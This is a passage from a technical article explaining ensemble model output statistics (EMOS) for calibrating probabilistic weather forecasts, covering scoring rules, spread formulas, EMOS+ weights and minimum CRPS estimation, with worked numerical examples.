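# Ensemble model output statistics: the standard baseline for calibrating weather forecasts, and where its normal distribution fails

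## What ensemble forecasts get wrong and how probability forecasts are scored

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression method for correcting weather forecasts. It turns a set of forecasts for the same place and time into one probability distribution, from which a user can read off the chance of frost or a range that should contain tomorrow's temperature nine times out of ten. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues introduced it in 2005, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. Researchers still commonly test new correction methods, which now mostly use machine learning, against EMOS.

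Most forecasts that need correcting come from numerical weather prediction, which weather services have used since the 1950s. A numerical model is a system of nonlinear differential equations that describe the atmosphere. A computer solves them forward in time from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. One run of the model gives one value for each place and time, such as 14 °C at noon on Thursday, with no indication of how far off it might be.

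A single forecast can be far off because the starting estimate is never exact and small errors in it grow. Since 1992 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have therefore run their models many times for the same period, with slightly different starting conditions or model settings. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now has 51 members and forecasts up to 15 days ahead (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). One member starts from ECMWF's best analysis of the current weather. The other 50 start from slightly altered versions of that analysis and include random variations in the model itself (Gneiting, 2014, *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*). ECMWF's forecast user guide treats the variation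 among members as an indication of how predictable the atmosphere is.

Ideally, the members would be a random sample from the distribution of possible weather. Even then, five members could only give probabilities in steps of 20 percentage points, and they would give no probability to values above the highest member or below the lowest. Five sorted members leave six slots for the observation, four between neighbouring members and two outside. If the observation behaves like one more member, each slot is equally likely, so it lands outside the ensemble one time in three. The range of an ensemble of $K$ members covers a share $(K-1)/(K+1)$ of the observations, or 96% for fifty members.

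### Bias and underdispersion

Real ensembles fall short of this ideal because of two systematic errors, bias and underdispersion. Bias is a persistent error in one direction. For example, a model whose grid smooths out a valley places the valley floor too high and tends to forecast temperatures there too low. Underdispersion means that the members lie too close together, so the observation falls outside their range too often.

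The ensemble on which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues tested EMOS had both faults. It consisted of five runs of one regional model over the Pacific Northwest, each using starting data from a different source, with forecasts reaching 48 hours ahead. The range of five members should contain the observation two times in three. In spring 2000 it contained the observed sea-level pressure 53.9% of the time and the observed surface temperature only 28.7% of the time. A simple regression for each member removed much of the bias and cut the typical error of the single pressure forecasts by 4 to 17%, but it did not fix the spread. Coverage for temperature rose only to 31.1%. Coverage for pressure dropped to 40.7%, because the correction had pulled the members closer together. Gneiting points out that this is bound to happen when a regression replaces each member with the best single forecast based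 on that member.

Ensembles have improved a lot since then. ECMWF compared its forecasts from 1996, 2005 and 2014 and found that the error of the ensemble mean had shrunk and the ensemble's spread had come closer to matching it. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's ensemble with a new AI ensemble. From the third day on, the ratio of spread to error in ECMWF's forecasts stays within a few percent of one for every headline variable except temperature two metres above the ground, the variable most people look up. Agreement between spread and error on a grid does not guarantee good forecasts for a particular weather station. Kocsis and Baran checked ECMWF's wind-speed forecasts at more than 9,000 stations in the second half of 2025 and found that statistical correction still improved them significantly.

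Ensembles can also be overdispersed, meaning their spread is too large. ECMWF lists this among the known issues of its AI ensemble, which comes from a model trained on past weather data. For temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, the spread exceeds the error from day 2 to day 8 of the forecast. A useful correction must therefore be able to narrow an ensemble as well as widen it.

An ensemble's spread can be wrong on average and still help predict the size of a particular day's error. Wider ensembles tend to precede larger errors, which forecasters call the spread-error relationship. In the Pacific Northwest ensemble, the variance of the members and the squared error of their mean had a correlation of 0.33 across individual pressure forecasts. Even if each day's error were a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance $\sigma^2$ that the ensemble got exactly right,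 the correlation could not exceed $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The squared error would be $\sigma^2 Z^2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the random variation in $Z^2$ limits the correlation with $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is the same every day, the correlation is zero even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

So a wide ensemble means that the error is likely to be larger, but it doesn't determine the actual error. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a forecast of uncertainty from spread should itself be probabilistic. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) compares the correlation between spread and error with its theoretical limit. It also warns that post-processing (statistical correction of a model's output, learned from past forecasts) can make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's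 while losing some of the information in its day-to-day changes.

On average, over many forecasts, the match should be exact. If the truth behaves like one more member of an $n$-member ensemble, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big]=\frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[S^2\big],$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble mean, $y$ the true value and $S^2$ the ensemble variance. The factor $(n+1)/n$ is there because the mean of a few members is itself a slightly noisy estimate. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, stress a trap in this equation. A constant bias of two degrees adds four to the left side and nothing to the right, so it looks just like a lack of spread. Somebody who responds by widening the ensemble has treated the wrong fault.

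### Calibration and sharpness

The standard terms for judging probability forecasts come from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it doesn't depend on the observed weather. The goal is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

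Calibration and sharpness are each easy to achieve without the other. A forecaster who issues the historical record of 4 July temperatures in Seattle as the forecast every 4 July is calibrated by construction, and anyone can announce a narrow range. In the Pacific Northwest pressure data, a forecast based only on recent observations, with no weather model, had intervals that were meant to contain two thirds of the observations and contained 67.0%, but they averaged 11.8 millibars wide. The raw (uncorrected) ensemble had a range of only 3.9 millibars, and observations fell outside it far too often.

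Interval coverage, the share of observations that fall inside a stated interval, is the simplest check on calibration. A rank histogram gives more detail. It shows how often, across many forecasts, the observation takes each rank among the sorted members, from 1 (below every member) to $K+1$ (above every member). A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. A U shape means that observations fall outside the range of the members too often, which usually points to underdispersion. A hump in the middle means too much spread, and a slope means bias. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the nine-member ensemble of an AI model gives nearly flat histograms, though two-metre temperature shows a very faint U, with a small excess at the outermost ranks.

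A forecast in the form of a full distribution has no members to rank the observation against, so the probability integral transform (PIT) is used instead. The PIT is $F(y)$, the forecast's cumulative distribution function $F$ evaluated at the observation $y$. One EMOS pressure forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia had a PIT value of 0.28, so the observed pressure lay at the 28th percentile of the forecast. Over many forecasts, the PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is read the same way as a rank histogram.

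Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, showed that a U-shaped histogram can also come from a bias that changes with the situation, and that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the second problem with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the correct distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. An "unfocused" forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. "Hamill's forecaster" always issues a wrong distribution, at random half a unit too high, half a unit too low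 or too wide. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and each forecaster's 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes.

An ensemble's spread can also match its error when the forecast is flawed. Dirkson and Buehner simulated a 50-member ensemble whose members had four times the truth's variance over time, and chose the correlations so that the spread still matched the error. The rank histogram was flat. But whenever the ensemble mean was far from average conditions, the truth typically lay among the least extreme members, and the ensemble overstated the chance of extremes. A flat histogram and matching spread are therefore necessary for a good forecast, but not enough to rank one forecast above another.

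### Proper scores

Ranking takes a scoring rule, which compares a forecast distribution with the value that occurred and returns a penalty. Not every plausible rule will do. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule $s$ proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution $Q$ can expect the lowest penalty by issuing $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[s(Q,y)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[s(P,y)\big]\quad\text{for every other forecast } P.$$

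The rule is strictly proper if only $Q$ itself reaches the minimum.

A rule without this property rewards forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the height of the forecast density at the observed value. A forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution then expects a higher reward for claiming that the outcome is certain to lie within 0.8 of zero, despite believing that the chance of this is only 58%.

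The score that dominates weather post-processing is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and an observation $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}$ equals 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. At each threshold $z$, the forecast gives a probability that the value will not exceed $z$. The formula squares the gap between that probability and what happened, a penalty known as the Brier score, and adds up the result over all thresholds.

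Take an ensemble of three members at 10, 12 and 14 °C and an observation of 13 °C. Between 10 and 12 the forecast probability is 1/3 and the right answer is 0, which costs $2\times\tfrac19$. Between 12 and 13 the probability is 2/3 and the answer still 0, which costs $\tfrac49$. Between 13 and 14 it is 2/3 against 1, which costs $\tfrac19$. The total is 0.78 °C. A single forecast of 12 °C would have cost exactly its absolute error, 1 °C, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is the absolute error. The score thus puts single forecasts and distributions on one scale, in the units of the variable. An equivalent formula shows how it treats spread:

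$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from the forecast. The forecast pays for its distance from the observation and gets back half the typical distance between its own draws. For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form, so it is cheap to compute.

The logarithmic score, which meteorologists also call the ignorance score, is $-\ln f(y)$, the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value. It too is strictly proper. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

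$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\tfrac12 z^2,\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The logarithmic score's penalty grows with the square of the normalised error $z$, whereas the CRPS grows only linearly once $z$ is large. For an observation two standard deviations from the forecast mean, the quadratic term is 2 and the CRPS is $1.45\sigma$. At six standard deviations, they are 18 and $5.4\sigma$. A few outliers can therefore dominate the average logarithmic score.

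The choice of scoring rule can change which forecast ranks higher. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each raw five-member pressure ensemble, to give it a density to score, and compared it with the wide forecast from recent observations alone. The ensemble was about twice as good by the CRPS, at 1.61 against 3.32 millibars, but worse by the logarithmic score, at 4.84 against 3.19. Its forecasts were usually close, but the fitted curves were so narrow that some observations fell many standard deviations from the mean, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily. For temperature, where underdispersion was worse, the ensemble's logarithmic score reached 21.45.

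They preferred the CRPS for its robustness. The statistician José Bernardo, however, held that only the probability a forecaster assigns close to the true value should count. In 1979 he showed that, among smooth scores that depend only on the density at that value, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper one. Atmospheric scientists have tended to answer that a near miss deserves some credit, which the CRPS gives and the logarithmic score does not. The CRPS also works for quantities without an ordinary density, such as rainfall, which is often exactly zero. Its robustness also means that an average CRPS barely reacts to rare extremes, so some versions weight them more heavily.

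In the simulation with four forecasters, both scores find the differences that the histograms missed:

| Forecaster | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Average scores from different places or seasons are hard to compare, since some weather is easier to predict, so papers often report a skill score instead. For the CRPS, where a perfect forecast scores zero, the skill is $1-\mathrm{CRPS}/\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ref}}$, where $\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average score of a reference forecast. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. The raw pressure ensemble has a skill of 0.52 relative to the forecast from recent observations. The same method has a much higher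 skill against a raw ensemble than against a good competitor. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, though for the skill version of the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.

### Model output statistics

Statistical correction is older than ensembles. In December 1972 the American meteorologists Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined model output statistics, which NOAA's *What is MOS?* describes as a statistical relationship between the quantity to be forecast and the variables that a numerical model predicts. This is usually a multiple linear regression, fitted to past model runs and the observations that followed. Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisory meteorologist, recounts that the approach was already in use in January 1972, when it supplied a map of rain probabilities for the contiguous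 United States in place of one that forecasters had drawn by judgement. For yes-or-no events like rain, the method gives a probability. For a quantity such as temperature, it traditionally removes the systematic error from a single forecast value but does not state the uncertainty. It also needs a long record of forecasts from an unchanged model, and a new version of the model requires new equations.

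EMOS applies this regression to ensembles to produce a whole probability distribution. Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues also published in 2005, instead places a separate probability curve around each bias-corrected member and averages the curves, giving more weight to members that have done well. Unlike a single normal curve, the resulting distribution can have two peaks or be skewed, but the model is more complex and harder to fit.

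## How EMOS sets the mean and the spread

Model output statistics predicts an observation from a linear relationship with one model run. An ensemble supplies several runs, so the natural extension is a multiple regression,

$$Y = a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_mX_m + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the coming observation, $X_1,\dots,X_m$ are the forecasts of the $m$ members and $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages zero. Textbook regression theory already turns this into a probability forecast. The mean of a normal distribution comes from the regression, and its variance is the mean squared error over past forecasts. Such a forecast has no bias and is wide enough on average, but it has the same width every day, however far apart the members lie.

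Gneiting and colleagues kept the regression for the mean and let the variance of the error depend on $S^2$, the variance of the members. The EMOS forecast is the normal distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\big(a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_mX_m,\; c + dS^2\big).$$

The method's other name, nonhomogeneous regression, refers to this error variance, which differs from one forecast to the next.

The coefficient $a$ corrects a constant bias. Each $b$ is the weight of one member, and together the weights also stretch or shrink the forecast. The variance has a fixed part, $c$, which remains even when all members agree, and a part that grows with the ensemble variance at the rate $d$. Neither $c$ nor $d$ may be negative, because the formula could then produce a negative variance. Some researchers compute $S^2$ by dividing by $m$ and others by $m-1$, which changes the fitted value of $d$ but not the forecast.

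### Interchangeable members

The equation gives each member its own weight, which makes sense only if the members have lasting identities. In the Pacific Northwest ensemble they did, because each member always took its starting data from the same source and so built up its own record of errors. The 50 altered members of the ECMWF ensemble are statistically indistinguishable, and a weight for member 17 would reflect nothing but chance. For such ensembles all the weights must be equal, and the model shrinks to

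$$\mathcal{N}\big(a + b\,\bar{x},\; c + dS^2\big),$$

with $\bar{x}$ the ensemble mean and only four coefficients to fit. Mixed cases are possible too. In 2014 ECMWF also ran a single forecast at higher resolution. Gneiting gave that run and the unaltered control member a weight each and the 50 others a common one, which takes six coefficients where the full equation would need 55.

Equal weights are a poor choice for members that differ systematically. On the Pacific Northwest ensemble, using only the ensemble mean, which weights every member equally, made the scores up to 7% worse.

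Averaging the members might also discard useful information. *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) tested this for temperature with two neural networks. One weighted each member separately, depending on the weather situation, and the other used only the ensemble mean and variance. The simpler network did as well or slightly better, though there may be better ways to extract information from single members. The number of members still matters. In *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024), post-processed forecasts one and two days ahead improved as members were added to a single control run, though each extra member helped less. The overall gain was larger on the second day.

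### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble for tomorrow noon has a mean of 10 °C and a variance of 1, and fitting to past data has given $a=0.6$, $b=0.95$, $c=1.5$ and $d=0.75$. The corrected mean is $0.6+0.95\times10=10.1$ °C. The corrected variance is $1.5+0.75\times1=2.25$, so the standard deviation is 1.5 °C. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. A normal curve fitted to the raw ensemble therefore gives a 90% interval from 8.4 to 11.6 °C, and EMOS gives a wider one, from 7.6 to 12.6 °C.

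The shift is only 0.1 °C here, but its size depends on the forecast. With these coefficients, a forecast of 12 °C does not change, 0 °C becomes 0.6 °C and 30 °C becomes 29.1 °C. A slope below one pulls forecasts towards a middle value, here 12 °C, which is the right correction when the ensemble mean strays too far from normal conditions.

The effect on the spread also depends on the day, and the same four coefficients can widen the forecast on a quiet day and narrow it on an unsettled one. EMOS raises an ensemble standard deviation of 0.5 °C to 1.3 °C. At a variance of 6 it leaves the spread unchanged, because $1.5+0.75\times6=6$. Above that it narrows the ensemble, so a standard deviation of 3 °C becomes 2.9 °C.

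### How much the spread adds

If the members' spread is unrelated to the size of the error, the fitted $d$ is nearly zero. The variance is then nearly $c$ every day, and EMOS reduces to ordinary regression. Gneiting and colleagues call the method robust because it uses the spread-error relationship only when the training data show one.

One example is the Hope Airport pressure forecast issued on 25 May 2000. The five members forecast pressures from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, a range more than three times the average. The coefficients, fitted to the 40 most recent days with data, included $c=5.74$ and $d=0.00$. Because $d$ was zero, the standard deviation was $\sqrt{5.74}$, or 2.4 millibars, and would have been the same if the members had agreed perfectly. The central two-thirds interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, about a third as wide as the ensemble's range, and contained the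 observed pressure.

Ignoring the spread was reasonable given those 40 days, when the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error was only 0.11. But the correlation was 0.33 over the whole half-year, so the unusual disagreement among the members probably did carry some information that 40 days of training data were too few to show. One good outcome doesn't show whether the narrow interval was justified. Such intervals weren't rare, either. The EMOS interval was shorter than the range of the raw ensemble in 28% of the pressure forecasts, even though the ensemble was underdispersed on average.

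Temperature at London's Heathrow airport gives a clearer picture of how much spread can add. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, corrected a year of ECMWF forecasts with a close relative of EMOS in which the standard deviation, not the variance, is a linear function of the spread:

$$\sigma = \gamma + \delta s,$$

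with $s$ the standard deviation of the members. The raw spread was far too small at first. The correction multiplied it by about 4 at the start of the forecast, by 2 a day later and by about 1.2 at longer range. They put the shortfall down to errors in the weather model and to small-scale weather at the station that a coarse model cannot represent. In their model, $\gamma$ supplies this missing uncertainty, much as $c$ does in EMOS.

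The coefficient $\delta$ stayed above zero for forecasts up to ten days ahead, so the spread carried some information, but not much. Estimated from the raw spread, the uncertainty varied from day to day by 20 to 55% of its average. After correction, it varied by only 5 to 20%.

Variation of that size has little effect on an average score. Suppose the true standard deviation of the error is 20% above its average on half the days and 20% below on the rest. A forecaster who knows which days are which gets a CRPS only about 1% lower than one who issues the average standard deviation every day. With swings of 50%, the CRPS is about 6% lower.

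The same swings matter much more for unlikely events. A fruit grower's frost threshold, for example, might be two average standard deviations below the forecast mean. A constant-variance forecast puts the chance of falling below it at 2.3% every day. If the standard deviation swings 20% above and below its average, the true chance is 4.8% on the uncertain days and 0.6% on the quiet ones.

### Other formulas for the spread

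Nothing in weather physics requires the variance to be linear in the ensemble variance. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, tried four formulas on the Heathrow data, making the standard deviation, the variance, or the inverse of either one a linear function of the same quantity for the ensemble. The four produced visibly different spreads from day to day, but they fitted the observations almost equally well, and none did much better than a constant variance. Letting the bias correction change with the seasons helped far more. Jewson advised keeping the constant variance until longer records of past forecasts became available.

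That advice is based on one station and one year, and on a likelihood score that depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. Jewson acknowledged that using the spread might score better under a measure that gives more weight to the tails. The finding that the formulas are hard to tell apart is easier to accept, because they differ mainly on the few days in a year when the spread is unusually small or large.

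A third common formula works with logarithms:

$$\log\sigma = b_0 + b_1\log s.$$

The logarithmic version is convenient because it keeps $\sigma$ positive whatever the coefficients are. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) uses it for temperature in central Europe. *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (Jobst, Möller and Groß, 2024) uses it with the mean of 50 ECMWF members in its benchmark EMOS for temperature at 283 German stations. *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2017) treats the variance, standard-deviation and logarithmic versions as three choices of link function, the formula that turns ensemble statistics into parameters of the forecast distribution.

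The table compares the three formulas. One uses the coefficients from the worked example, and the other two have coefficients chosen so that all three agree in value and slope when the ensemble's standard deviation is 1 °C.

| Formula for the corrected standard deviation | Ensemble 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{1.5+0.75\,s^2}$ | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.87 |
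| $1+0.5\,s$ | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| $1.5\,s^{1/3}$ (logarithmic) | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 2.16 |

When the ensemble spread is between 0.5 and 2 °C, the choice makes little difference to a user. When the members nearly agree, the logarithmic version allows a very narrow forecast distribution, while the other two keep its standard deviation above a minimum of $\sqrt{c}$ or $\gamma$. That minimum is useful if the members tend to agree on a wrong value.

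Jewson and colleagues removed the seasonal mean and standard deviation from all their data before fitting, so that one set of coefficients could serve the whole year. The UK's Met Office is now taking a similar approach. *Recent updates to the Met Office IMPROVER post-processing system* (Moseley, Ayliffe and colleagues, 2025) lists the replacement of plain EMOS with a version based on anomalies, or departures from the climatological average, for temperature, wind speed and gusts.

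### Negative weights and EMOS+

When each member has its own weight, some fitted weights are often negative. At Hope Airport, the weights of the five members were 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29. Read literally, the third weight means that a higher pressure forecast from that member lowers the predicted pressure.

The cause is correlation between members. In least-squares regression with two forecasts, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one, the weight of the second is

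$$b_2=\frac{r_2-\rho\, r_1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of the two forecasts with the observations and $\rho$ is their correlation with each other. The weight is negative whenever $r_2<\rho\, r_1$. With $r_1=0.90$, $r_2=0.85$ and $\rho=0.96$, the weights are 1.07 and −0.18, although the second forecast is a good one. The two forecasts share most of their errors, and the regression subtracts a little of the worse one to cancel part of what they share. But if $r_2$ rises to 0.87, the weights become 0.83 and 0.08. A tiny change in the data flips the sign, so a negative weight is weak evidence about the member that carries it. EMOS usually minimises the CRPS instead of the squared error, but highly correlated members cause the same trouble.

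The AVN, ETA and NGM members at Hope Airport were near-duplicates, and their forecasts had pairwise correlations between 0.93 and 0.97 over the 40 training days. All three took their starting data from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. AVN, the most accurate of the three, got the large weight of 0.38, ETA got the negative weight, and NGM got almost none.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, EMOS+, which allows no negative weights. It starts from the ordinary fit, sets any negative weight to zero, recomputes the ensemble variance from the remaining members and fits the other coefficients again. The procedure repeats until no weight is negative. At Hope Airport this took two rounds:

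| Coefficient | EMOS | Without ETA | EMOS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 135.61 | 143.23 | 130.34 |
| Weight of AVN | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Weight of GEM | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Weight of ETA | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of NGM | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Weight of NOGAPS | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| $c$ | 5.74 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| $d$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing ETA changed NGM's weight from 0.01 to −0.09, so NGM was removed too. The final forecast uses one member of the correlated group plus GEM and NOGAPS, which start from Canadian and US Navy data. The intercept is much larger than a usual bias correction because the weights add up to only 0.87 and pressures are around 1,010 millibars, so the weighted sum alone falls about 130 millibars short. Leaving out two of the five members raised the standard deviation by only 0.03 millibars. Across the whole test, EMOS and EMOS+ forecasts were equally good.

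EMOS+ also changed the estimates of $d$, the coefficient on the ensemble variance. For pressure, $d$ was negligible on most of the 39 test days with EMOS but above zero on most of them with EMOS+. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate members can hide a real relationship between spread and error.

With the negative values gone, *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) interprets the weights, after scaling, as the relative performance of the members in the training period. A weight measures what a member adds to the others, so the weights don't necessarily rank the members by quality. If members A and B are both better than C, but A and B nearly coincide while C makes independent errors, C may deserve more weight than B.

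Software can also keep the weights from being negative by fitting their square roots. The R package that Yuen, Baran and colleagues (2018) document in *Ensemble Model Output Statistics* includes both this option and the stepwise one. IMPROVER, the Met Office's open-source post-processing code, fits the square roots whenever it weights members separately, and it always squares the parameters behind $c$ and $d$.

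### Reading probabilities and new members off the curve

The EMOS forecast is a complete distribution, so a user can ask it about any threshold. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that the temperature stays at or below $t$ is

$$P(Y\le t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the worked example, the chance of less than 8 °C is $\Phi(-1.4)$, or 8%. A normal curve fitted to the raw ensemble would give 2%. All such answers come from one curve and so cannot contradict each other. A separate regression for each threshold could, for instance, make 7 °C or less more likely than 8 °C or less.

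Some users need ensemble members rather than a distribution, for example to drive a flood model that takes one weather scenario at a time. Members can be drawn at random from the distribution, but Gneiting and colleagues prefer evenly spaced quantiles, at the levels $i/(m+1)$ for $i=1,\dots,m$. In the worked example, five members at levels 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 have temperatures of 8.6, 9.5, 10.1, 10.7 and 11.6 °C. Their range covers two thirds of the probability, as it should for a calibrated five-member ensemble. The new ensemble can be any size, regardless of the size of the original.

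Jewson and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the original members and moves them:

$$x_i' = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{s}\,(x_i-\bar{x}).$$

In the worked example, a member at 11 °C moves to 11.6 °C and one at 9 °C moves to 8.6 °C. The adjusted members have the corrected mean and standard deviation, but they stay lopsided or split into two groups if the original members were. Whether to keep those features depends on whether they were reliable in past forecasts, which fitting the four coefficients does not check.

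### What the model leaves out

A normal distribution is symmetric and has one peak, so EMOS cannot reproduce an ensemble that splits into two groups. Suppose the arrival time of a cold front is uncertain, and half the members forecast 4 °C for noon and the other half 12 °C. The ensemble mean is 8 °C and the variance is 16. With the coefficients of the worked example, EMOS issues a mean of 8.2 °C and a standard deviation of 3.7 °C. It gives a 21% chance of a temperature within a degree of 8.2 °C, where there are no members, and an 11% chance of one within a degree of 4 °C. Bayesian model averaging can keep both peaks. Gneiting and colleagues thought that using a single normal distribution would do little harm with five members, but noted that larger ensembles sometimes do suggest several peaks. Quantities such as rain, which cannot fall below zero, need a different distribution, though its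 parameters can still be tied to the ensemble.

EMOS also treats every place, hour and variable separately, so its forecasts don't show how they vary together. If each of two neighbouring valleys has a 30% chance of frost, the chance that both freeze is 9% if the events are independent and 30% if they always coincide. A road service with one gritting truck needs to know the chance that both freeze, which the two EMOS forecasts don't provide. Similarly, a map of the 90th percentile of temperature correctly summarizes each point but doesn't show temperatures likely to occur everywhere on the same day. Separate fits for successive hours can make the forecast jump from one hour to the next, unless the coefficients are constrained to change smoothly.

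The raw ensemble contains such links because each member is a physically consistent run of the model. Gneiting's review recommends correcting each quantity separately and then restoring the links with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. One version, ensemble copula coupling, gives the corrected values the same rank order as the original members. If one member was the warmest in two neighbouring valleys before the correction, it is still the warmest in both afterwards.

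## How the coefficients are estimated, and the first test

Gneiting and colleagues choose the coefficients that would have given the lowest average CRPS over a set of recent forecasts. To find them, a computer has to work out that average for many trial values, which is fast because the CRPS of a normal distribution has a closed form. With forecast mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, observation $y$ and $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$,

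$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. If the observation equals the forecast mean, the score is $0.23\sigma$, so a narrower forecast scores better. If the observation lies several standard deviations away, the score is close to $|y-\mu|-0.56\sigma$, the absolute error minus a discount that grows with the stated uncertainty, so a wider forecast scores better.

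In the worked example, the raw ensemble had a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, which EMOS changed to 10.1 °C and 1.5 °C. If the temperature turns out to be 12.5 °C, the corrected forecast has $z=2.4/1.5=1.6$ and a CRPS of 1.62 °C. A normal distribution fitted to the raw ensemble has $z=2.5$ and a CRPS of 1.94 °C. Moving the mean by 0.1 °C accounts for 0.10 °C of the improvement, and widening the distribution accounts for the other 0.22 °C.

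On another day, the same forecast might precede an observation of exactly 10 °C. The correction would then worsen the score, from 0.23 for the raw ensemble to 0.35 for EMOS. Averaged over the two days, EMOS still scores better, at 0.99 against 1.09. The fitting procedure makes the same trade-off over hundreds or thousands of cases, allowing worse scores on some days to get a better average.

### Minimum CRPS estimation

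The procedure has five steps:

1. Take $k$ past forecasts and the observations that followed. Each training pair $i$ consists of the member forecasts $X_{i1},\dots,X_{im}$, their variance $S_i^2$ and the observation $Y_i$.
2. Choose trial values for the coefficients and compute the mean and variance that EMOS would have issued in each case.
3. Divide each error by the forecast standard deviation to get a standardised error,
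$$Z_i=\frac{Y_i-(a+b_1X_{i1}+\dots+b_mX_{im})}{\sqrt{c+dS_i^2}}.$$
4. Put the standardised errors into the closed formula and average the scores:
$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{c+dS_i^2}\left[Z_i\big(2\Phi(Z_i)-1\big)+2\varphi(Z_i)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$
5. Change the coefficients so that the average falls, and repeat until no small change lowers it further.

Ordinary least squares has a formula for the best coefficients, but here the computer has to search. Gneiting and colleagues used the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm, a standard method that works out which way is downhill from the slope of the average score and from how that slope changed over earlier steps. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, point out that the closed formula also gives these slopes exactly. For a single forecast they are

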